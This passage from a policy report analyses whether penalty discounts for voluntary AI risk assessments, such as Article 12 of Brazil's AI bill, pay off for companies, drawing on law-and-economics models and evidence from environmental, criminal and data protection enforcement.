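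If Norvale does assess the tool, it pays a cost c. It then faces a chance p₁ of a fine from which the authority deducts a fraction d, so its expected cost is c + p₁ × (1 − d) × F. Norvale saves money by assessing when

c < F × [p₀ − (1 − d) × p₁]

Brazil's AI bill caps fines at R$50 million. The other figures in this example are invented. If a company, Norvale, has a 2% chance of being fined the maximum, its expected fine is R$1 million. A 20% discount for assessing its risks would lower that to R$800,000, assuming the assessment doesn't change the chance of a fine. Norvale would save money on average if the assessment cost less than the R$200,000 difference.

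An assessment leaves a record, which can make a penalty more likely. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes what happened to the Coors Brewing Company in Colorado. In a costly review of its own brewery, Coors discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department, which would never have known about the emissions otherwise, then used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

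Suppose Norvale's record raises the chance of a penalty from 2% to 2.5%. The expected fine is then 2.5% of R$40 million, or R$1 million, the same as without an assessment. The higher chance of a penalty cancels the benefit of the R$10 million reduction, and Norvale still has to pay for the assessment.

The general break-even point comes from setting the two expected fines equal, so that p₀ × F = p₁ × (1 − d) × F. The fine cancels out, which leaves

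p₁ / p₀ = 1 / (1 − d)

A 20% discount no longer lowers a company's expected penalty if the assessment record makes a penalty 1.25 times as likely. A 50% discount lowers it unless the record at least doubles the likelihood.

Since F cancels out, a heavier fine does not move the break-even point, but it does increase how much a company can gain or lose by assessing. Suppose assessment were optional for a company with a turnover of €50 billion that faces the EU's maximum fine of 3%, or €1.5 billion. With a 2% chance of being fined, its expected fine is €30 million, and a 20% discount would save it €6 million if assessing left that chance unchanged. If assessing raised the chance to 2.5%, the company would gain nothing, as with Norvale in Brazil. At 3% it would lose €6 million, whereas Norvale would lose R$200,000.

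Lawsuits make the assessment record riskier for a company, because a penalty discount doesn't reduce damages. Suppose that whenever the authority fines Norvale, rejected applicants also win R$30 million in court. Without an assessment, Norvale has a 2% chance of paying R$80 million, so its expected cost is R$1.6 million. With one, the discount lowers the total to R$70 million, but the chance of paying it is 2.5%, so the expected cost rises to R$1.75 million.

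An assessment can also make a penalty less likely by helping Norvale find and remove the bias. If this halves the chance to 1%, Norvale's expected fine falls by R$600,000 to R$400,000, but R$500,000 of that reduction would occur without any discount. The discount is worth d × p₁ × F, so it is worth least to the companies whose assessments do most to prevent violations. Its main use is to offset the risk that the assessment record creates for the company.

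### When a company already knows what it did

The record is most dangerous to a company when the company hands it to the authority, because a penalty then becomes certain. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses this case. In its model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act, know whether they have committed it, and can report themselves. Someone who has committed the act can either confess and pay a sum smaller than the full sanction s, or stay silent and face a probability p of an examination that reveals the act and leads to s.

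People who care only about average cost will confess if the sum they are certain to pay for confessing is no more than p × s, the chance of being caught times the penalty. If the authority sets the sum at exactly that level, committing the act costs as much on average as before, so just as many people avoid it. The authority also saves the expense of examining those who have confessed.

The necessary reduction is s × (1 − p), which is nearly the whole fine when detection is rare. With a R$50 million fine and a 2% chance of detection, Norvale would confess only if the fine fell to R$1 million, a discount of 98%. A 20% discount would attract only companies that thought they had at least an 80% chance of getting caught anyway. Kaplow and Shavell's condition is the same formula with p₁ set at 100%.

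| Penalty discount | How far a record can multiply the chance of a penalty before assessing stops paying | Lowest chance of getting caught at which confessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 90% |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 80% |
| 50% | 2 times | 50% |
| 75% | 4 times | 25% |
| 98% | 50 times | 2% |

Kaplow and Shavell thought that discounts in practice were often too small to make confession worthwhile. A somewhat smaller discount might be enough for a cautious company, which would rather pay R$1 million for certain than risk losing R$50 million. They also argued that the reduction should shrink as the authority gathers its own evidence, since a company that confesses the day before an inspector arrives gives the state very little.

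Kaplow and Shavell's model fits a company that knows it has dumped chemicals better than it fits Norvale, which may not know that its ranking tool marks down disabled applicants. They acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Such a firm has nothing to report until it investigates, and the prospect of having to report may discourage it from investigating.

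### When looking costs more than ignorance

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, asked why a company would watch its employees for wrongdoing if the law held the company responsible for whatever it found. One of their examples is a securities firm that records its brokers' telephone calls. The recordings discourage fraud, but they are also evidence of any fraud that still occurs.

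In one numerical example, five employees offend if the company doesn't monitor them, and the authority has a one in five chance of detecting each offence, so the company pays one fine on average. If the company monitors them, only three offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The company then pays one and a half fines on average, 50% more than without monitoring, even though it has prevented two offences.

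Raising the fine makes this worse, because the company multiplies a larger amount by one and a half. Arlen (1994) had earlier proved this mathematically in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* and named it "perverse effects". Even when monitoring lowers a company's liability, the reduction may be too small to make monitoring worthwhile for it. In another of Arlen and Kraakman's examples, monitoring prevents three offences out of five but saves the company only a third of one fine.

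By the formula above, a company whose expected number of fines rises by half needs a discount of more than a third before monitoring saves it money. Arlen and Kraakman recommend two fines, a high one for companies that failed to monitor, investigate or report, and a lower one for those that did all three. Suppose each offence does R$10 million of harm and monitoring costs R$2 million. The lower fine should be R$20 million, so that a company with a one-in-two chance of detection pays an average of R$10 million per offence, equal to the harm. The higher fine must be at least R$32 million to make monitoring cheaper, so the discount is at least 37.5%.

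The reduced fine is still substantial so that a good monitoring programme doesn't free a company from all liability. If it did, the company could expand a harmful line of business as long as its procedures were in order.

Arlen and Kraakman assume that companies maximise profit and that courts can tell good monitoring from bad. They focus on deliberate misconduct by employees, though they say the basic structure of their analysis also applies to accidental harm for which a company is liable without fault. One part of the analysis doesn't fit AI products very well. A broker who knows about the recordings may decide not to cheat, but testing Norvale's ranking tool reduces the harm from its bias only if someone then corrects the tool.

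Pfaff and Sanchirico model that situation more directly. In their model, a company doesn't know what environmental harm it is causing and can't fix it without investigating. If it investigates, it learns the exact harm and then decides whether to fix it. The authority is more likely to discover the problem if the company has investigated.

Suppose a flaw does R$10 million of harm, and the authority has a 30% chance of discovering it if the company has investigated and a 15% chance if it hasn't. For an informed company to make the right decision about fixing the flaw, its expected fine should equal the harm, which requires a fine of about R$33 million. But the expected fine for a company that never investigated is then only 15% of that, or about R$5 million.

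The company does better not to look for the flaw, whether fixing it would cost R$7 million or R$12 million. At R$7 million, society would gain R$3 million from the fix, but the company would pay more for it than its expected fine of R$5 million if it stays ignorant. At R$12 million, the fix isn't worthwhile, and looking would only raise the company's expected fine from R$5 million to R$10 million.

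Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is to raise the fine for companies that did not investigate, in this example to about R$67 million. Companies that investigated pay half as much, because the formula halves the fine when a record doubles the chance of a penalty. A company that leaves the flaw in place then faces an expected fine of R$10 million, whether or not it investigated.

In the model, a company either investigates or doesn't, learns everything if it does, and removes all the harm if it fixes the problem. In practice, AI testers often miss things, and a correction may only partly work. A company that expects its tests to miss the bias has less to gain from them, so the discount needed to persuade it to investigate is probably larger than in the model.

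### Designing the discount

Article 12 leaves the reduction to the authority's discretion. If Norvale thinks it has an even chance of getting 20%, the discount is worth R$100,000 rather than R$200,000. It then takes a smaller increase in the chance of a penalty to cancel the assessment's financial benefit, and an increase of a ninth because of the record is enough.

A fixed percentage would remove this doubt, but a single figure would suit some violations and not others. Users quickly notice a faulty public chatbot, so Norvale's own record might make a penalty only a tenth more likely, and a 10% discount would offset that. Rejected applicants cannot see that a ranking tool is biased, so the record could increase the chance of a penalty much more. If it tripled that chance, the discount would have to exceed two-thirds.

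Arlen and Kraakman criticise the US federal sentencing guidelines for organisations on similar grounds. In the 1990s, the reductions depended partly on the company's size and the offender's seniority, when they should have depended on how much the company's own efforts raised the chance of detection. For some large companies, reporting, cooperating and accepting responsibility might only halve the fine, which gave them no reason to report an offence that the government would probably not discover. An AI regulator could avoid both problems by publishing several percentage reductions, with the largest for harms that outsiders can hardly detect.

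Regulators must also decide whether to reward the assessment itself or what the company does about the result. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties only for companies that disclose and correct their violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico would reward the investigation even if the company did neither. A company that fears finding a problem too expensive to fix will avoid looking if it would lose the discount by leaving the problem unfixed. Under their scheme, the company still has a reason to fix flaws when doing so costs less than the harm, because its expected fine for an unfixed flaw equals the harm.

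This argument is more convincing for spilled beer than for discrimination. Few legislators would want to reduce Norvale's fine if the company had found that its tool marked down disabled applicants, then sold it unchanged because correcting it cost too much. The argument also works only if fines are high enough to make companies correct their tools. If Norvale's expected fine is R$1 million and the correction costs R$3 million, the fine gives the company no reason to correct the tool.

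If a company gets a reduced penalty only when it both assesses its risks and corrects the problems it finds, it may not do the assessment if it doubts it can make the corrections. A regulator could instead give a small reduction for the assessment and a larger one for the corrections. Arlen and Kraakman favour splitting rewards in this way in many cases.

Legislators can also protect the record. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes how several US states made confidential reports from regular environmental self-audits inadmissible in court and barred opposing lawyers from obtaining them. Pfaff and Sanchirico counted 21 states with some form of this privilege by 2000. If the protection were perfect, p₁ would equal p₀ and Norvale would keep the full R$200,000.

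Arlen and Kraakman object that such a privilege also protects the guilty employees and makes the authority spend money rediscovering what the company already knows. The privilege removes a deterrent to looking for problems but gives the company no incentive to do so. They are equally doubtful about a milder rule, under which officials could read the record and use it against individuals but not against the company. They write that it "strains credulity" to suppose that companies would trust officials to ignore what they had read.

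That last objection would be much weaker if the company handed over its record only after the authority had proved the violation from other evidence. The record could then reduce the fine without having helped to prove the violation. But regulators would have to stop requesting assessments before anything had gone wrong, a power Brazil's bill gives them. And if the protection extended to private lawsuits, rejected applicants might lose their best evidence.

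A law could instead raise the fine for companies that did not assess. Adding 25% to a normal fine of R$40 million produces the same two fines as taking 20% off R$50 million, so it hardly matters whether the law calls the difference a surcharge or a discount. The level of the lower fine does matter, because deducting 20% from a fine that was already too low makes breaking the law cheaper for every company with an assessment on file.

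Legal caps and a company's ability to pay limit surcharges. The R$67 million fine in the example above would exceed Brazil's cap, and a startup might not have that much money. Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that neither limit applies.

They also propose a narrower surcharge, for problems that the company would have fixed if it had known about them. If Norvale could have removed the bias for R$50,000 by dropping one question from the application form, its failure to do so is good evidence that it never looked. The authority would need to know roughly what the correction would have cost, but it wouldn't need to see any assessment.

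A surcharge is somewhat like a duty to assess, since a company that breaks the substantive rules pays more if it hasn't done the assessment. Someone who wants assessment to stay optional might object to it for that reason. Unlike a duty, a surcharge costs nothing to a company that never breaks those rules, so the shop that recommends shoes could go on ignoring it.

### Assessments made only for the discount

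If any document qualifies for the discount, the cheapest one is the best investment. Suppose a proper assessment of the ranking tool costs R$150,000 and a completed template costs R$2,000. The template contains nothing incriminating, so the chance of a penalty stays at 2% and Norvale gains R$198,000. The proper assessment raises the chance to 2.5%, which cancels the value of the discount, so Norvale loses R$150,000 unless it also corrects the tool.

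A discount can therefore reward careless companies more than careful ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico also warn that, under schemes that reward disclosure, a company that has investigated nothing may invent a report of moderate harm to draw attention away from something worse. For example, a developer might disclose that its tool handles unusual fonts badly, in the hope that nobody asks about disability.

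A minimum standard would help, and the authority could apply it without working out the ideal assessment. Arlen and Kraakman suggest a simpler way to judge monitoring, by asking whether the company left out a further step whose benefits would have exceeded its cost. If Norvale could have compared the scores of disabled and other applicants in a day, using data it already had, but didn't, the authority could refuse the discount.

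Pfaff and Sanchirico have a more surprising answer, which is to set the fine according to how the authority discovered the violation. Continue with R$10 million of harm and detection chances of 30% and 15%. Suppose that 70% of the companies caught after investigating are caught through a revealing document, against 20% of those that never investigated. The authority fines a company about R$13 million if such a document led it to the violation and R$80 million if it had to manage without one. The expected fine is R$10 million for both kinds of company. (The article's text puts the lower fine at one-third of the harm, but its sums balance only at one and a third times the harm.)

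Under this rule, a company gets a large reduction if its thorough file helps to convict it, but no reduction for a blank template, which reveals nothing. Oddly, a company would sometimes be better off if the inspector found its most damaging memo. The authority would also need good statistics on how it detects violations, which no AI regulator has yet. Without them, it might still give its largest reductions to companies whose own records contained the decisive evidence.

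### Small firms, large developers and weak enforcement

The discount is worth very little to a small firm. According to the law firm BMA's summary of the 2023 text, the bill also limits a company's fine to 2% of its group's annual turnover in Brazil. A startup with a turnover of R$10 million would risk at most R$200,000 for a violation. If the chance of a penalty is 2%, a 20% discount on that fine is worth R$800, which might pay for filling in a short form but not for testing.

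The startup may care more about the other sanctions that BMA lists, which include suspension. If a ban on its only product would cost it R$5 million, a 2% chance of a ban is an expected loss of R$100,000. An assessment that made a ban a fifth less likely would be worth R$20,000, or 25 times the discount on the fine.

Large developers have more to gain from a reduced penalty where fines rise with turnover, because the cost of an assessment rises much more slowly. Many people also watch their products, so the authority may well discover a violation without the company's record. If the chance of a penalty were 20% without an assessment and 21% with one, a 20% discount on a R$50 million fine would leave a large developer R$1.6 million better off on average, before the cost of assessing. But under Brazil's cap, this sum would be the same for a company with R$3 billion in turnover as for one with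 R$300 billion, and it would matter little to the second. If the developer would have assessed its product anyway, the authority gives up part of the fine and gets nothing in return.

When enforcement is weak, almost any discount is worth little. If the chance of a penalty is 0.2%, a 20% discount on R$50 million is worth R$20,000, and even complete immunity is worth only R$100,000. Keeping a record of the assessment can also multiply the chance of a penalty by more when that chance starts low. An authority that catches 0.2% of violators could easily become five times as likely to catch Norvale if it had the company's record, but one that already catches 90% couldn't become much more likely to.

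Companies may respond to more than the size of the fine. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that laws also deter misconduct by expressing social condemnation of it. Brazil's bill calls the assessment a good practice, which might persuade some managers that respectable companies do one. But Arlen and Kornhauser conclude that this kind of deterrence also requires governments to detect misconduct reliably.

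A discount therefore can't replace inspectors, although saving their time is one of the arguments for it. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare an enforcement agency to an army in peacetime, which costs money even when nobody attacks. Either raising the chance of a penalty from 2% to 4% or raising the discount from 20% to 40% would double the discount's value to R$400,000. But the larger discount would cut the expected fine for companies that assess to R$600,000, while the extra enforcement would raise it to R$1.6 million, and to R$2 million for companies that don't assess.

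## What reduced penalties achieved in environmental, criminal and data protection law

No penalty discount for assessing AI has been in place long enough to measure its effect. Article 12 of Brazil's AI bill is not yet law, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. The longest comparable record comes from American environmental law, where since 1995 companies have been able to avoid most of a fine by finding, reporting and correcting their own violations. Criminal courts and data protection authorities have also offered reductions, but have had far fewer occasions to grant them.

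### The EPA's offer

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides a fine into two parts. The "economic benefit" component recovers what a company gained by breaking the rule, such as the price of a filter it didn't buy. The "gravity" component is added as punishment. Under its Audit Policy, introduced in 1995, the agency can waive the gravity component, but the company still owes the economic benefit.

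The revised policy (EPA, 2000) sets nine conditions for a 100% reduction. The company must discover the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, not through monitoring the law already requires. It must report the violation within 21 days and before the agency or an outsider would probably have found it. It must also correct the problem (normally within 60 days), prevent a recurrence and cooperate with officials. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger.

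A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75% reduction in the gravity component of its penalty. If that component is $1 million, a company whose manager finds the violation by chance and reports it saves $750,000, and finding it through a systematic audit programme would save only $250,000 more. Most of the reward is therefore for disclosing and correcting the violation, whereas Brazil's Article 12 would reward the assessment itself.

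Like Article 12, the Audit Policy gives companies no firm promise, because it only guides officials in negotiating settlements. The agency has seldom used the exclusion for serious harm. According to its own figures, quoted by EHS Daily Advisor, nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, and the agency refused relief on that ground fewer than a dozen times. Either officials were lenient, or companies that had done serious harm rarely came forward.

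### What companies confessed

By October 1999, some 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA cited these numbers as evidence of success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico coded 137 cases disclosed under the Audit Policy from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, and compared them with more than 20,000 violations from the agency's ordinary enforcement in the same years.

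Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations disclosed under the Audit Policy, but only 17% of those that officials found through ordinary enforcement. The telephone company GTE, for example, had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 of its sites. Illegal emissions, the main focus of ordinary enforcement, accounted for few of the disclosures.

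A missing report can be serious if it leaves a fire brigade unprepared for a chemical spill, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines the agency had proposed before any discount. These averaged $5,674 per violation in Audit Policy cases, $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in civil court cases. Self-reported violations usually drew lower proposed fines than other breaches of the same law.

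The structure of the discount may explain much of this, because it takes the largest proportion off the penalties of companies that profited least from their violations. The agency waived GTE's gravity component of $2.38 million and charged it only an economic benefit of $52,264, so the company saved 98% of the total. By the formula in the previous section, confessing was worthwhile if GTE thought it had more than about a 2% chance of getting caught. A hypothetical factory that saved $800,000 by not treating its waste water and faced a gravity component of $200,000 would save only 20% with a full waiver, so it would gain by confessing only if it thought detection was at least 80% likely.

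Other explanations are possible. Missing paperwork may be easier to find than a leak. A company may confess to small violations to distract officials from large ones. Companies also have more reason to avoid reporting an illegal discharge than a late form, because admitting to the discharge gives private plaintiffs a better basis for a claim. Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test which explanation was right, and they knew how the fine was split between its two parts in only eight cases, including GTE's.

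Their data also cover only violations that companies disclosed. If a factory's audit revealed a leak and the factory repaired it without telling anyone, the environment benefited but the data don't include the case. The study is therefore good evidence of what companies disclose when offered a discount, but weak evidence of how many audits the discount caused. Three very large cases supplied 44% of the self-reported violations, but reporting failures still dominated a count of only the first violation in each case.

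Article 12 doesn't separate profit from punishment, so it would not reproduce the distortion in the EPA's formula, but it would leave Norvale exposed to lawsuits from rejected applicants. If Brazilian regulators added a reward for disclosure, companies might often report missing pages in their technical documentation but rarely report ranking tools that mark down disabled applicants.

### Confession under pressure

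The same offer was open to every company, but only some took it up. Earlier work by Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or when the agency had singled them out for closer attention. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) summarises this research as showing that companies disclose violations when they fear getting caught. It also quotes a letter in which the EPA urged small steel mills to disclose violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections".

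Inspectors don't choose facilities at random, which weakens this evidence. They tend to visit facilities they already suspect, and those facilities have more violations to disclose. Some of the link between inspections and self-disclosure may therefore reflect the underlying violations rather than pressure from inspections.

*Corporate Self Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the Audit Policy. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used it and whose violations came to light in other ways. But inspectors probably caught many of the companies in the second group, so any effect of inspections on use of the policy would have been hard to detect.

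The case for pressure is somewhat stronger, and it is consistent with the calculation in the previous section. The study of 551 companies also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, which fits the same calculation.

### Whether companies that disclosed became cleaner

Disclosing a paperwork violation could still be useful if the company then managed its plant better. Toffel and Short (2008) tested this in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* with 688 facilities that had disclosed violations and about 19,300 that had not. They matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections and violations, and the same enforcement record, in each of the two previous years. They then followed both groups for up to five years.

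The measure of environmental performance was the number of accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, at facilities that had to report them. Such releases fell by 20% at the disclosing facilities relative to the others, or about one fewer every three years at facilities that had averaged 1.7 a year.

The average combines facilities with clean records, where disclosers had 23% fewer abnormal releases than similar facilities that did not disclose, and facilities with recent violations, where the difference was 7%, too small to distinguish from chance. Inspectors seem to have recognised this difference. They reduced their visits to disclosers with clean records by 23%, but did not detectably reduce visits to those with poor records. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* (Stafford, 2007) had also found that disclosers faced less scrutiny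 afterwards. For a well-run factory, fewer inspections may have been a more attractive reward than the smaller fine, although the EPA never promised them.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reported that companies that disclosed their own violations improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. The compliance result needs some caution, because inspectors who visit a factory less often have fewer chances to find violations. Pollutant releases are a better measure, though companies report those themselves.

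Matching also can't rule out that a change in management led to both the disclosure and the fall in releases. A factory whose past record looks just like its neighbour's might hire a conscientious environmental manager, who starts an audit programme, reports some old violations and replaces the worst tanks. Its releases would then fall, but the manager might have done all of this without any discount. The study supports treating disclosure by a company with a clean record as a sign of good management, but it doesn't establish that the lower penalty produced that management.

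*Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) examined factories in Michigan, a state that offers companies confidentiality for their audits and immunity for violations they report. Its statistical model accounted for factories choosing whether to audit and for gaps in the compliance data. The study found no significant long-run effect of auditing on compliance or on the probability of an inspection. This is a reason not to assume that the improvement at disclosing facilities came from their audits, though it doesn't prove that audits are useless, since a study of one state's factories could miss a modest effect.

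They also found that larger Michigan factories and those under stricter regulation were more likely to audit, while factories with poor compliance records were less likely to. The first finding fits the main argument for an optional assessment, which is that risky companies will choose to assess and harmless ones won't, but the second contradicts it. An AI authority might see the same pattern, with big suppliers of recruitment software filing careful assessments and the companies most likely to break the law filing none.

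### Comparing the laws of different states

These studies all compare companies that took up an offer with companies that didn't. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) instead compares the rewards that American states offered. States adopted different rewards at different times, so Guerrero and Innes could examine whether toxic emissions from, for example, a state's paper mills changed after a new law, relative to paper mills elsewhere. Their data cover 93 industries in all fifty states from 1989 to 2003.

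They distinguished three kinds of reward that states offered: the audit privilege described in the previous section, a reduction in the punitive part of the fine similar to the EPA's, and complete immunity for violations that a company reported. Privilege was associated with emissions about 16% below the sample average in one version of the model and 8% below in a version that accounted for emissions carrying over from year to year. Complete immunity was associated with emissions 12% higher in the first version and 4.5% higher in the second. Partial reductions were associated with lower emissions in every version, but the effect was not always statistically significant.

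This explanation matches Arlen and Kraakman's advice to keep the reduced fine substantial. A partial reward encourages companies to look for problems, whereas full immunity also removes much of their reason to prevent them. The results suggest that privilege encourages companies to look for problems too, although Arlen and Kraakman thought it gave them no incentive to do so.

Of the 22 states with immunity laws, 20 also had privilege. The model adds the two effects together, so a state with both would have had emissions about 4% lower than a state with neither, a difference that could well be due to chance. The estimates therefore suggest that immunity cancelled most of the benefit of privilege.

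The partial reductions seemed to work best where states offered them only to small businesses, with emissions 9% to 11% lower. But only two states did so, and other changes in those states could have produced the result. More generally, states choose when to pass audit laws, and a law passed in the year that an industry modernises will appear to have reduced that industry's pollution. Guerrero and Innes controlled for fixed differences between states and for factors such as industry sales, research spending and voting patterns, but they had no data on how many companies carried out audits, and much of the pollution they measured was legal.

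### A reduction that courts almost never granted

Since 1991, companies sentenced for federal crimes in the United States have been eligible for lower fines if they had good internal controls. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, a court gives a company a "culpability score", which normally starts at five points and determines the range of the fine. An effective compliance and ethics programme takes off three points, which cuts both ends of the range by 60% for a company that would otherwise have stayed at five. With a base fine of $10 million, the range would fall from $10 million–$20 million to $4 million–$8 million.

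*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), by the US Sentencing Commission, reports that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced in the thirty years from fiscal year 1992 received the reduction for an effective compliance programme. Nearly 90% had no such programme. Reductions for cooperating with investigators and accepting responsibility were common, but only about 1.5% of organisations sentenced under the fine guidelines received one for reporting the offence before the government began investigating.

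The Commission counted only convicted organisations, so its figures cannot show whether companies ignored the offer. A good programme can keep a company out of that group by preventing the offence or by persuading prosecutors to settle without a conviction. Suppose 100 companies with good programmes and 100 without commit the same offence, and prosecutors secure convictions against five of the first group and 60 of the second. The sentencing records would then contain 12 companies without a good programme for every company with one, even though half of all the offenders had good programmes.

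Some of the 4,946 never had a chance of the reduction, because the fine guidelines don't cover some offences, including most environmental crimes, and courts need not work out the full score for a company that clearly can't pay. Judges may also reason that a programme was ineffective because it failed to stop a crime, although under the guidelines a single failure does not prove this.

The figures show that a company planning its compliance budget could hardly have relied on a judge's discount. If the guidelines encouraged companies to set up programmes, they probably did so by describing a good programme to prosecutors and boards of directors. Similarly, a low number of discounts under Article 12 would not by itself mean that the article had failed. To judge that, an authority would also have to know how many companies had assessed their systems and never come to its attention.

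### Fixed percentages in Brazilian data protection law

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, has the same maximum fine as the AI bill and requires the data protection authority, the ANPD, to consider good practices and governance. In February 2023 the ANPD tried to reduce uncertainty by issuing a regulation that turns such factors into percentages, which the AI bill does not do.

| What the company did | When | Reduction in the fine |
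|---|---|---|
| Ended the infringement | Before the ANPD opened a preliminary inquiry | 75% |
| Ended the infringement | After that, but before formal proceedings | 50% |
| Ended the infringement | During formal proceedings, before the first decision | 30% |
| Adopted a policy of good practice and governance, or showed that it consistently used procedures to limit harm | Any time before the first decision | 20% |
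| Reversed or limited the effects on people | Before any inquiry or proceedings | 20% |
| Reversed or limited the effects on people | After that, but before the first decision | 10% |
| Cooperated or acted in good faith | No set time | 5% |

If these rules applied to a fine of R$10 million for Norvale's ranking tool, a governance policy would save R$2 million, and ending the discrimination before the ANPD started asking questions would save R$7.5 million. The ANPD gives its largest reduction to a company that finds and stops an infringement early, which is hard to do without some kind of assessment.

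The penalty reduction for governance is less well designed. A company can earn the 20% by adopting a policy after the authority has started proceedings, so the reduction gives it no reason to adopt one sooner. Article 12 is better because it requires the assessment before release. An AI regulator that borrowed the ANPD's percentages would need to set an earlier deadline.

Companies have had little experience of these reductions. In July 2023 the ANPD imposed its first fines, two of R$7,200 each, on Telekall Infoservice, a very small telecoms company. The fines were for processing personal data without a legal basis and obstructing the authority's inspection. A 20% reduction would have saved the company R$2,880 in total, less than a lawyer might charge to write the policy. The authority's other early sanctions fell mainly on public bodies, which the LGPD exempts from fines. These cases therefore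 can't show whether fixed percentage reductions persuade companies to improve their governance.

### Codes of conduct and security standards

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the closest legal parallel to the AI Act's Code of Practice. Industry associations can write codes of conduct for their members, and under Article 83 authorities must consider adherence to an approved code when they decide on a fine. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so even a small reduction could save a large company a lot of money. However, the article sets no percentage for any reduction. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, failing to follow a code can count against a company if the failure is directly relevant to the infringement.

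The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, but Belgian and French authorities approved the first two EU-wide codes of conduct, both for cloud services, only in 2021. When private companies join a code, an accredited body monitors whether they follow it and can suspend or exclude them. They therefore accept extra supervision without knowing how much membership would reduce a fine.

Cloud companies probably came first because the GDPR allows a company that processes data for others to use its adherence to a code as evidence that customers can trust it with the data. A cloud provider can therefore use the code to win customers. The slow start suggests that a vague discount attracts few companies by itself, but we can't tell how much of the delay was due to the weak reward and how much to the work of getting a code approved, which would have delayed even an attractive offer.

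Several American states offer a larger reward for information security. Under Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, a company whose security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard can use this as a defence against certain claims over a data breach. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law of the same year protects companies only from punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

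These laws are better evidence of what legislators will offer than of what companies do in return. Their different starting dates don't readily allow the kind of comparison that Guerrero and Innes made, because a factory stands in one state while an online retailer has customers in all of them. A retailer in Ohio may follow the standard because of contracts with banks or the law of another state. Counting reported breaches would also mislead, because a company that adopts a good standard keeps better logs and notices intrusions it would have missed before.

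### What carries over to AI developers

The environmental findings apply best to companies like the suppliers of recruitment tools, because there may be thousands of them, they vary in size and in how careful they are, and the law can describe much of what they must not do. Large suppliers would probably respond more than small ones, and suppliers with good records would probably make better use of their assessments than those with bad records. Legislators also have some reason to prefer a partial reduction in penalties to complete immunity.

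They apply much less well to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Toffel and Short had 688 disclosing facilities to study, whereas only six companies signed the White House Accord. If two of six developers improved their testing after a new discount, no statistical method could separate the effect of the discount from that of a change of management, pressure from a large customer or a frightening incident at a rival.

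Environmental hazards are also easier to test for than the risks of a new AI model. An environmental auditor usually knows which substance to measure and what the legal limit is. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, whose technicians had to monitor 140,000 points in Texas for escaping emissions. This took a lot of work, but each reading had a clear meaning. Someone testing how a new model could help an attacker has no complete list of points to check and may not recognise a dangerous result. Reduced penalties can therefore encourage companies to do more testing without improving the tests.

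AI companies also have hardly any past fines from which to estimate how likely a fine is, how large it would be and how much the authority would take off, so they may well ignore the offer of a discount. When the EPA offered its discount, companies already knew that the agency inspected factories and punished violations. Finally, the EPA excludes violations that cause serious harm, the cases in which an AI developer would most want a discount. The Audit Policy therefore provides little evidence of how companies would behave if an assessment could reduce the fine for a disaster.

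### The data that would settle the question

None of the environmental studies shows how many companies carried out an audit because of the reduced penalty. To find this out for AI, a regulator would need to know which companies had assessed their systems, including those that never broke the law. It could ask them in a confidential survey, with the answers withheld from its enforcement staff. It would also need a comparison group of companies that were not offered the reduced penalty. It could create one by introducing the offer in some sectors a year before others or, better, by choosing companies at random to receive it.

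Such an experiment is feasible for ordinary AI providers. If 30% of companies assess their systems without a discount and 40% do with one, a regulator would need about 350 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Independent experts should grade a sample of the assessments without knowing which group they came from, because companies offered a discount might produce only blank templates.

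Measuring whether the discount reduces harm would be harder. If 2% of providers had a serious violation each year and the discount cut this by a fifth, the same reduction as for abnormal releases at disclosing facilities, the regulator would need more than 17,000 companies in each group to detect the difference. It would need far fewer if it tested the products itself instead of waiting for complaints. For example, it could send ranking tools pairs of CVs that differ only in whether they mention a disability. If 30% of the tools failed without the discount and 24% with it, about 850 tools in each group would be enough.

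Starting with their first AI fine, authorities could also publish how they discovered each violation, whether the company's own assessment led them to it, the fine before any reduction and the size of the reduction. Companies could then estimate how much an assessment would save them, and researchers could check whether having an assessment on file makes a fine more likely.

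## Whether voluntary assessment has become standard among AI developers

Rewards and legal duties add little if developers would assess their systems anyway. Supporters of voluntary commitments think serious developers already do. The published record largely supports this view for the flagship models of the leading American companies, but much less so for lesser releases, AI agents and Chinese developers.

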